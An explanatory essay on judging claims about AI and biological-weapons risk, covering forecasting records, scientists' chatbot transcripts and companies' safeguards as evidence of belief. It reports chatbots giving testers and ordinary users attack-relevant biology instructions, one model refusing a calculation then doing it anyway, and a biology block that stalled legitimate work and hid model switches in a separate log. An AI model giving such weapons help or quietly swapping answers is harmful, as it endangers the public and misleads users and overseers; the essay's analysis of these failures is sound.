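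A later panel did not show the expected rise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters for the same institute. The survey took place no earlier than August 2025, after o3 had met the condition. The median risk for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were not the same forecasters, and they may have given companies credit for new safeguards. They may also have found the test score less alarming once AI had reached it. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* it measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Outsiders should be careful with forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that", because the first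 panel's 1.5 percent was a poor guide to what similar people thought once AI had met the condition.

### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events she calls 70 percent likely will occur. Nobody can judge this from one forecast, since an event with a 70 percent probability still fails to happen 30 percent of the time. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones, if she gives every event the same probability and it matches how often such events happen overall.

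The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and the ability to tell events apart:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) mentions a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. That forecast would score 0.25 whether or not an attack happened, so the outcome could not affect the experts' record.

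A short record of correct forecasts may be luck. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get eight or more right about 5 percent of the time, because 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences have at least eight correct answers. If all 68 participants in the 2025 study had tossed coins, about four of them would have done this well. A journalist who interviewed only those four would be quoting experts who had been right at least 80 percent of the time.

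The difficulty of the questions also matters, since anyone can build a good record by predicting that unlikely things will not happen. In the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. An outsider should compare a forecaster's record with the score that rule would have earned on the same questions.

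### Why quiet years settle little

Suppose a sceptic puts the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, an alarmist puts it at 1.5 percent, and three years pass without such an epidemic.

| | Sceptic (0.3%) | Alarmist (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of three quiet years | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Brier score for a quiet year | 0.000009 | 0.000225 |
| Brier score for a year with an epidemic | 0.994 | 0.970 |

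Dividing 95.6 by 99.1 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.96. An outsider who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the alarmist a 49 percent chance of being right. Halving the alarmist's odds would take about 57 years without a human-caused epidemic. A single such epidemic would multiply those odds by five, if investigators could agree that people had caused it.

The Brier score is not much use here either. Both forecasters get nearly perfect scores in a year without an epidemic and terrible ones in a year with one, even though one of them thought an epidemic five times as likely as the other did. If their scores also covered forecasts about elections and wars, the difference between them would disappear.

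*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces the 2022 tournament's median forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity. Superforecasters gave this a 0.25 percent chance of happening by the end of 2030, and experts gave it 1.22 percent. By 2100, the figures were 4 and 10.25 percent. If 2030 ends without such a disaster, the superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.75 percent chance and the experts 98.78 percent, so the result will barely favor either group's forecast over the other.

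So far, accuracy on questions that resolve quickly has not shown whom to believe about the rest. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of the long-run risks.

### Analysts with secret evidence

Intelligence analysts also ask people to rely on secret evidence, and researchers have scored some of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numerical probabilities in the internal versions of their reports but left them out of the finished ones. Two experts outside the analysts' division later recorded the outcomes.

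The analysts did very well. About 94 percent of their forecasts fell on the right side of 50 percent, and their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Someone who gave the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts were also somewhat underconfident, because events they thought likely happened more often than they had forecast and events they thought unlikely happened less often.

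Secrecy therefore does not prevent good forecasting, but it is less clear that the secret evidence made these forecasts good. In their reply *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out that the best teams in a US government forecasting tournament, volunteers who worked largely from public information, had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar periods. The volunteers and the analysts answered different questions, so the comparison is loose. Tetlock and Mellers also think it helped that the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers. A company's scientists may or may not face anything similar before their chief executive speaks in public.

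This accuracy is weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. The analysts chose from nine values, and the lowest above zero was 1 in 10, so an analyst who thought an event 0.3 percent likely and one who thought it 1.5 percent likely would probably both have written zero. The figure of 0.240 also implies that either about 40 or about 60 percent of the events happened, so a typical question was very different from one about an epidemic. About 96 percent of the forecasts covered less than a year, and more than half earned a score of 0 or 0.01, which Tetlock and Mellers take as a sign that many were easy. They add that the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so an analyst whose only error was failing to predict World War III could still rank first.

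Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, answered part of this criticism. They examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration was again very good, and Mandel and Barnes found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason. This gives outsiders more reason to trust such analysts on ordinary political questions, but it doesn't show how well they forecast events that almost never happen.

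### When a record carries over

A track record is most useful for predicting how well someone will answer similar questions. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, and their skill was surprisingly consistent. Someone who forecast political events well one year would probably do so again the next, but nobody has shown that the same person would be good at judging a virologist's private test results.

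The forecasts also need to give numerical probabilities. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". The general responsible for the phrase meant that the chances were not too good, but Kennedy took it as encouragement. Researchers cannot reliably work out afterwards what probability such wording was meant to convey. One comparison of US intelligence reports with an internal prediction market had readers estimate the probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on that work, notes that the readers' estimates correlated strongly with their own opinions, so the researchers may have been partly scoring those opinions rather than the reports.

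Finally, a track record has to include the forecasts that went badly or had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes began with 2,315 forecasts and scored about two thirds of them. They excluded forecasts with no number attached, and about a fifth of those with numbers because their outcomes were ambiguous. They also checked whether these exclusions had made the analysts look more accurate. The Brier score worsened from 0.074 to 0.090 when they put the ambiguous cases back, and to 0.097 when they put back the forecasts without numbers and treated each as fifty-fifty. Anyone with a private record could publish the same sort of count without revealing any biology. If a company says only that it correctly predicted the abilities of its last model, outsiders cannot tell how many predictions it made.

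### From AI abilities to attacks

If a claimant meets all these conditions and has an excellent record of predicting what AI models can do, that record would support the claimant's next claim about a model's abilities. It would support a claim about attacks much less, because the risk of an attack depends mostly on factors outside the model.

Righetti's report sets out the missing steps for an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. Its model starts with the number of people who have a relevant education. It then estimates what share of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Testing an AI model can inform the estimates of how many people could make a virus and perhaps how many would be stopped, but it provides almost no evidence about how many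 want to try.

With these inputs, Righetti puts the present risk at 0.15 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 1.4 percent. If AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, and nobody added further safeguards, the estimate would rise to 1.0 percent, with a range from 0.15 to 13 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 percent. An increase is plausible, but the ranges are so wide and overlap so much that a reader could accept the model and still not know whether today's risk is above or below 1 percent.

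The survey by Parry and colleagues shows how easily forecasters can misjudge the practical effect of a model's abilities. The survey asked a panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with AI and 12 percent of those with only the internet to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Virologists had the highest median forecasts, at 40 and 30 percent, and superforecasters had the closest, at 16 and 8 percent, but the groups of forecasters were small enough that the differences between them could be due to chance.

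One panel underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, and another overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. An outsider who concluded from the first error that experts underestimate AI, and so raised every expert forecast, would have made the second error worse.

After hearing the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They thought practical skill mattered, and their median estimate would be 0.7 percent if a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it.

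The same panel made some forecasts that outsiders may be able to check fairly soon. It expected that if someone repeated the trial, 7 percent of novices with AI would finish the core tasks using 2026 models, and 11 percent using 2030 models. A result of 30 percent would show that the forecasters had overcorrected for their first mistake. That result would also be better evidence about the danger than several more years without an epidemic.

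Other forecasts from 2026 cover longer periods or broader harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The forecasters mostly had cyberattacks and critical infrastructure failures in mind and mentioned deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often, so the figure is of little use in judging a biological warning.

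In September the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk forecasts made by AI models, including some for human-caused epidemics. One reason to trust them, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), is that a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But the four models' estimates of the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, and a benchmark of questions that have already resolved cannot show which estimate is right. All four models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which make claims of their own in this debate.

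The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October, ends with nine predictions that its authors call falsifiable. The predictions concern how the first major AI-enabled attack would happen, so nobody can properly score them until one occurs.

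## Scientists' chatbot transcripts in the New York Times, April 2026

Outsiders can score a forecast once the outcome is known, but many warnings about AI and biology come as examples, which are harder to score. On 29 April 2026 the New York Times published Gabriel Dance's article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, in which scientists described or shared alarming conversations with chatbots. The Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the full text as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*.

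An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. He told the Times that one evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen harder to treat and how to attack the public with it. He said it answered questions he had not thought to ask, with a "level of deviousness and cunning" that he found chilling. He would not name the product because he had signed a confidentiality agreement, and he asked the newspaper to leave out the pathogen's name and other details. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

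Other scientists gave the Times more than a dozen transcripts. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared conversations with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude about airborne release, livestock diseases and a toxin. He held back others that he considered too dangerous. A scientist in the Midwest, who stayed anonymous for fear of professional reprisal, had asked a Google research tool how to make a virus that once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. He said the instructions contained errors but could still have helped a malicious person significantly.

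In the replies that the Times printed, the three companies denied that the answers were dangerous, but not that the exchanges had taken place. Google said its biology experts had found the information publicly available and not harmful. *'Deviousness and cunning'* quotes a fuller statement to the magazine Inc., in which Google added that the answers were too vague to act on and came from a model no longer in the Gemini app. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said plausible-sounding text was very different from what someone would need to act. OpenAI said one of the examples did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. These replies are testimony too, since none came with search results or expert reports that an outsider could check.

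The Times also showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Dance did not report how many of the seven were unimpressed, so readers cannot tell whether these two opinions were typical.

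### What the newspaper could confirm

Dance saw the wording of the transcripts, and Times staff also got sensitive answers from ChatGPT and Claude, so readers don't have to rely on the scientists' honesty to believe that the models sometimes give such answers. Relman's exchange is less certain, because Dance attributes the account to him and doesn't say that the newspaper saw the conversation.

A journalist usually cannot tell whether an answer is correct. A TIME reporter who watched a similar demonstration admitted in *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* that they could not confirm the instructions on the screen would work. Convincing answers can be wrong, as many were in the 2025 laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but chose the right materials about as often.

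A chatbot's answer may be correct but add nothing to what an attacker could find online in an hour. Google's reply addresses this only in part, since public information can still take an expert to find and put together. An answer that is both correct and new may also be useless to someone without the skill or equipment to follow it. Esvelt produced more than a transcript in 2023, when he had ChatGPT explain how to assemble a dangerous pathogen and a colleague took the unassembled components to a White House meeting. This showed that the components could be obtained, but a genetic engineer obtained them, so it is weak evidence about novices.

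Some of these distinctions disappeared in retellings. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, calls the plans "actionable" and treats the tests as confirming that AI had enabled harm. It omits the companies' replies and the errors in the virus instructions. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, included both in its account.

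### Selected examples

If 2 percent of a model's conversations about biology look alarming, a tester who holds 200 conversations has about a 98 percent chance of having at least one alarming transcript to show (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98). The table repeats the calculation for other rates, assuming that each conversation is equally likely to look alarming, independently of the others.

| Share that look alarming | At least one in 10 | At least one in 200 | At least one in 2,000 |
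|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 2% | 18% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If an outsider knows that the tester held 200 conversations, one alarming transcript is strong evidence that the rate of such conversations is not as low as 0.01 percent. The tester would be about 50 times as likely to get at least one if the rate were 2 percent. But the transcript barely helps distinguish 2 percent from 20 percent, because the tester would almost certainly get at least one at either rate. If the tester held 2,000 conversations, getting at least one would be only five to six times as likely at 2 percent as at 0.01 percent. Dance did not report how many conversations the scientists had held.

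Published refusal rates suggest that even more than a dozen transcripts could be flukes. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on 398 questions that they thought models should refuse to answer for ordinary users, asking each question ten times. The strictest model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4 percent of the time, and the most permissive, DeepSeek-V3.1, refused 5.6 percent of the time. At those rates, someone who asked each question once would expect about 14 answers from the strictest model and about 376 from the most permissive, so either model could produce a dozen worrying transcripts. The study recorded only whether a model gave a substantive answer, so the accuracy of those answers is unknown.

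The failures also clustered by topic, so they were not independent, contrary to the assumption behind the table. A single topic, which Marshall and colleagues did not name, accounted for 42 to 45 percent of the questions that each of the four strictest models should have refused but answered. Testers reporting honestly could therefore disagree, with a specialist in that topic finding that the safeguards hardly worked and a colleague in another field finding them excellent.

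*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of selection mathematically. In the model, a sender has many true examples and passes one to a listener who wants a slightly different outcome from the one she wants. She tends to pick an example near one extreme, even though she very probably has another that would give the listener an almost exact picture. A listener who knows the direction of her bias and how many examples she had can correct for the slant, but still learns less precisely than from a typical example. If the sender can commit in advance to a rule for choosing, she picks a representative example instead.

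Outsiders know that Esvelt wants companies to censor more biology and share it only with approved users, but they don't know how many conversations he chose from. Testers could safely publish that number, including the conversations in which the model refused, and explain who picked the examples. Before starting, they could also agree to report on every twentieth conversation, whatever it contained.

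Outsiders should also ask how the chatbot's answers compare with what a web search turns up. A second biologist could spend a fixed time answering the same questions with a search engine, and a third could mark both sets without knowing which came from the model. The marks could be published without revealing any of the biology. This would be much cheaper than the trials that measure uplift, but it would test only the answers, not what people could do with them. Outsiders should ask the companies the same questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that companies gave readers too little information to interpret the results of their biological tests, except for standard question sets.

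A low rate of alarming answers is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can also hold 200 conversations. An expert might recognise the one useful answer among them, but a novice would have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The scope of a witness's expertise

A microbiologist can judge whether a laboratory step makes sense and whether other scientists have already published it, at least in his own field. Even there, one expert's judgment may not be enough. TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with doctorates averaged only 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test on questions in their declared areas of expertise, while o3 scored 43.8 percent. An expert who could not have solved a problem may find it hard to tell whether the model's solution is right. If several experts graded the answers separately, outsiders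 could at least see how much they disagreed.

To judge whether an answer would help an attacker, someone also has to know what attackers already understand, where past weapons programmes ran into trouble, and what the police would notice. Relman's alarm was partly about such matters, since "deviousness and cunning" describes the planning of an attack more than its microbiology. His work advising the government is relevant to that judgement, but his standing as a microbiologist adds little. A security official would be better placed to say whether the weakness the chatbot pointed out was real.

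Kuhn's opinion carries more weight on this point because he specializes in weapons. He told the Times that experienced attackers may find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make the virus. If he is right, the least scientific parts of the transcripts could be the most useful to an attacker, and a panel of virologists might underrate them. Google's biology experts might have underrated them too, because the answers they judged harmless were not only about biology.

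Some of the experts' apparent disagreement arises because they picture different attackers. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared making a virus to reassembling a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could do it. But like Kuhn, he worried about what experienced people might do with AI. The transcripts therefore seem to support concern about skilled users more than about novices, although much of the public debate is about novices.

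### Testimony under a confidentiality agreement

Relman's agreement would have stopped him from naming the product whether the chatbot's answers were alarming or dull, so the missing name is no reason to disbelieve him. But it makes his account much harder to test. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all had to respond to Esvelt's transcripts, but no company had to respond to Relman's story, and any company that wanted to dispute it would first have had to identify itself.

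Other researchers cannot repeat Relman's test, check whether the later safeguards work, or look up how often the product normally refuses. The refusal rate matters because, given the range that Marshall and colleagues found, a failure that would be surprising from one of the strictest models would be routine from one of the most permissive. Whatever Relman's character, the agreement also removes much of the risk of being caught in a falsehood that Hume wanted witnesses to face.

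Confidentiality also affects which testers the public hears from. Some testers hired by AI companies did not speak to the Times. They may have seen worse and stayed silent because of their contracts, or they may have seen nothing worth reporting. Outsiders cannot tell which, so a few alarmed testers are poor evidence of what testers as a group believe.

Companies can write less restrictive agreements. SecureBio has published scores from its tests of an unreleased model, with comparisons to other models and to human experts. A contract could allow a tester to name the product, the date and the number of conversations after the company has had time to fix the problem. The company that hired Relman could still let him disclose these details, or explain why it won't.

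### Why such witnesses deserve a hearing

Testers such as Relman see products before the public does, sometimes with fewer safeguards. They spend hours with a model where a journalist may spend minutes, and they can notice a dangerous idea that a layperson would miss. Relman also said the chatbot answered questions he had not asked, which suggests that it added something of its own as well as elaborating on an expert's prompts.

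In one of Esvelt's conversations, ChatGPT refused to make a calculation, saying that others could easily misuse it, and then made the calculation anyway. Readers can see without knowing any biology that the safeguard failed by its own standard, and one well-attested example is enough to refute a claim that safeguards always hold. But the companies had made a different claim, that the answers gave no real help. Refuting that would require showing that an answer was correct, hard to find elsewhere and useful to a realistic attacker.

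Google's other defence, that its newer models refuse more, has some independent support. Marshall and colleagues found that the Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9 to 12 percent of the hazardous questions, compared with roughly 45 to 54 percent for the next generation. When they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July 2026, its refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent within weeks. But over a similar period, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2 to 52.3 percent. A transcript can therefore go out of date quickly, and the current product may be more or less cautious than the transcript suggests.

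In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published evidence from ordinary users' conversations with ChatGPT. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that hundreds of people had asked about biological weapons and poisons, and that experts in biology and counterterrorism judged some of the answers accurate and potentially usable in an attack. Together, these experts had the mix of expertise needed to make that judgment. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI's own employees thought a high-school biology student could follow some of the instructions.

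These reports make it harder to dismiss the April transcripts as the product of unusually skilled testers. They are still selected examples, and The Decoder considers it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or only make existing information easier to find. OpenAI could probably estimate from its own records what share of such requests received a substantive answer, and could publish that figure without releasing any conversations.

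## Costly safeguards and resignations as evidence of belief

A company gives something up when it blocks its own customers' biology questions, whereas anyone can warn about biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted products over biological risk in 2025, and in June 2026 Anthropic launched the model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. Three months later, one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned shortly before he would have received company shares. Outsiders who cannot inspect the evidence can still ask whether someone who did not believe in the danger would have acted this way.

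### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up the same amount by making it whether it is true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can carry information, but less as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

Suppose the danger from a model is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and only the company knows the figure. The public wants precautions that match the danger, while the company wants them 10 points stronger. If the company named exact figures, the public would learn to subtract 10, the company would learn to add more, and the figures would become useless. The most the company can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 30. The public then takes the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A company that knows the danger is exactly 30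 would like a response of 40, which is equally far from both, so it prefers the high message only when the danger is above 30. If the company wanted precautions 25 or more points too strong, nothing it said would convey anything. (The model assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the error.)

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can convey more than words. In a version of his example, employers would pay able workers 2 and other workers 1, but cannot tell them apart. A certain amount of education costs an able worker 0.75 and any other worker 1.5. The extra pay of 1 makes the education worthwhile only for able workers, so it is a *costly signal* of ability that employers can rely on even if the courses taught nothing useful.

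A safeguard can work in the same way, although here the companies differ mainly in what they expect to gain. It separates believers in the danger from non-believers only if

non-believer's gain < cost < believer's gain

Suppose a filter costs an AI company $50 million in computing and lost customers, and a biological disaster involving its model would cost it $10 billion. A company that believes in the danger thinks the filter lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth $100 million, so it installs the filter. A company that does not believe in the danger thinks the reduction is 0.01 points, worth $1 million, and leaves the filter out. But if the filter also brings either company $60 million in good publicity or legal protection, both will install it, and outsiders cannot tell from the filter which one believes in the danger.

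| Situation (millions of dollars) | Cost | Non-believer's gain | Believer's gain | Who installs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit only | 50 | 1 | 100 | Believers |
| Publicity or legal benefit added | 50 | 61 | 160 | Both |
| Same benefits, costlier filter | 100 | 61 | 160 | Believers |

If a company would recover the $50 million it spends on a filter through publicity and legal benefits, the spending is not evidence that it believes its warnings about AI and biological weapons. To show that belief, it would have to spend more than it would get back.

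Outsiders seldom know how large the added benefit is. If they think there is a 40 percent chance that it would persuade a company that doesn't believe in the danger to install the filter, and a company that does believe would certainly install it, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. An outsider who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the company believed in the danger should raise that to about 71 percent after seeing it install the filter.

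The law gives companies reason to warn investors of a danger whether or not they believe it is serious. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares spent 93 of its 335 pages on risks, including the use of AI models to build deadly weapons. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that a prospectus differs from Anthropic's earlier warnings, which the company could make at little risk, because a prospectus carries legal liability. But a company has more to fear from leaving a risk out than from overstating one, so managers who privately thought the danger remote would probably have listed it too.

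### What the 2025 safeguards cost

In May 2025 Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4, including classifiers that block a narrow class of answers about weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that a prototype raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and required 23.7 percent more computing. Anthropic used smaller classifiers in the released product. In January 2026 Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that they made up close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models and cut into the company's margins.

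That percentage could amount to a lot of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If running its models cost a third of that, and classifiers accounted for 5 percent of the cost across all models, Anthropic would spend about $280 million a quarter on classifiers. The one-third is a guess and Amodei's figure covers only some models, so the true amount may be much lower. A reputation for safety might also be worth that much to a company of this size.

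The safeguards blocked legitimate work for few customers, and Anthropic let businesses it had vetted use the model without the real-time filters. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also rejected "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose burdens would be out of proportion to their benefits. A company that did not believe in the risk could have adopted safeguards on this scale, so they are modest evidence of belief. The timing adds a little more evidence. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started work on the safeguards while its latest model still did not need them, because it expected that later models might.

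OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological capability as a precaution. Such a rating is expensive only because a company's own rules attach safeguards to it, and those safeguards varied a great deal across the industry. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, noted that by late August Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, which AI companies had been denying three months earlier. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to defeat. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and xAI had announced filters without explaining them, while its model still answered direct requests about a chemical weapon.

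The four companies had made nearly the same statement, but only two had shown much sign of sacrificing anything to act on it. The later announcements are also weaker evidence of belief than the first. Once Anthropic had acted, a rival that did nothing risked looking careless, so even a company that didn't believe the statement had a reason to follow.

The companies are also not bound to keep paying for these safeguards. Stein-Perlman quotes clauses in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that could let each company relax its safeguards if competitors don't have them. Amodei worries that companies will drop their classifiers one after another to save money. A company that sincerely believes in the danger might still want such a clause, because its classifier prevents little harm if attackers can use a rival's unprotected model. But outsiders should treat these safeguards as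 evidence of belief only while a company keeps them running.

### The block on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic went much further in June 2026. When classifiers flagged a question to Fable 5 as biology, a weaker model answered it or the user got a refusal. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, Anthropic admitted that it had expected the block to frustrate legitimate users. A revised classifier reduced these interruptions by about 85 percent, mostly by allowing ordinary questions about health and education. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. The company badly wants customers in these fields because it regards biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good.

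Nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much business the block lost it. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* reports that the company withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June, less than a week after its release, so early sales are little help in estimating the block's effect. Mowshowitz attributes slower growth in the third quarter to other causes, including Anthropic's rules on keeping customers' data, several unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI.

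The block also made the model harder to check. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that the Claude Code program recorded a switch to the weaker model only in a separate log, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A safeguard can be good evidence that a company believes its claim about a model and still make that claim harder for others to test.

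The cost of the block depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. It was expensive compared with an unfiltered release, but Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months until it had a more precise filter. The crude block probably cost less than that delay, because it let customers it didn't affect start paying. A company whose published policy required strong biological safeguards might therefore have chosen the block for commercial reasons even if its managers doubted the danger. It would still have been giving up revenue to keep to a policy it had written itself, which suggests some belief, either in the danger or in the value of keeping promises.

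The August change is just as hard to interpret. A company that believed the risk was real would stop blocking questions about blood tests once it had a better filter, but so would a company tired of complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's next round of updates addressed complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals as it prepared to sell shares. Outside testers could help by measuring whether the new filter blocks hazardous requests as often as the old one did.

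### From belief to danger

Even a perfect signal of belief shows only that the company is sincere. Suppose an outsider again starts with a 20 percent probability that a model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon. Suppose also that the company would come to believe this 90 percent of the time if it were true and, because it is cautious and its tests are imperfect, 45 percent of the time if it were false. The company's belief would then carry a likelihood ratio of 2, so an outsider who became certain of that belief should move from 20 to 33 percent.

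In practice, the action is an imperfect sign of belief. If non-believers would install the filter 40 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, the company installs it in 94 percent of cases where the danger is real (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) and 67 percent of cases where it is not (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4). The ratio falls to 1.4, and the outsider should raise the probability that the danger is real only to about 26 percent. The filter barely changes this estimate, though it raised confidence in the company's sincerity from 50 to 71 percent.

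A company may also buy an expensive safeguard even if it thinks a disaster is very unlikely. In the example, a $50 million filter is worth buying if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss by more than half a percentage point. Buying the filter shows only that the company thinks it lowers the chance by at least that much.

This fits Anthropic's statement in 2025 that it could not rule the danger out. The company described the possibility that AI could help people make such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established". Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) added that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how large the risk was. The company had found that people planned a hypothetical weapons acquisition much better with Claude Opus 4 than with the internet alone. But its 2024 laboratory pilot, with eight participants and an earlier model,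 had found no benefit from AI.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examined the published tests in June 2025. It concluded that they were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but it judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating the protections. These conclusions are compatible, because a precaution can be sensible before anyone has proved the danger. Epoch AI reasoned that low scores would have been reassuring, but the models were now getting high scores, which are ambiguous.

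Epoch AI also questioned the scoring of one trial, in which Anthropic set the threshold for significant added risk at five times the score of people using only the internet. Those people scored 25 percent, so people with AI would apparently have had to score 125 percent. Epoch AI acknowledged that the scale might go above 100, but Anthropic had not given its range.

Epoch AI points out that companies have some reason to underreport dangerous abilities, because finding them leads to extra safeguards and inconvenience. This makes Anthropic's admission somewhat more believable than a reassurance would have been, unless the company benefits from alarm in other ways, which a later section discusses.

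Anthropic has since described the risk with more confidence. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 the company's measurements showed AI might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. In August 2026 Anthropic said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". Over the same period it expanded its restrictions from a narrow filter to a block on nearly a whole science, so it was at least acting in line with its words. But Amodei was looking back on a time when Anthropic had said only that it could not rule the danger out, so anyone judging the 2025 decision should use what the company said then.

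### Contractor conversations without filters

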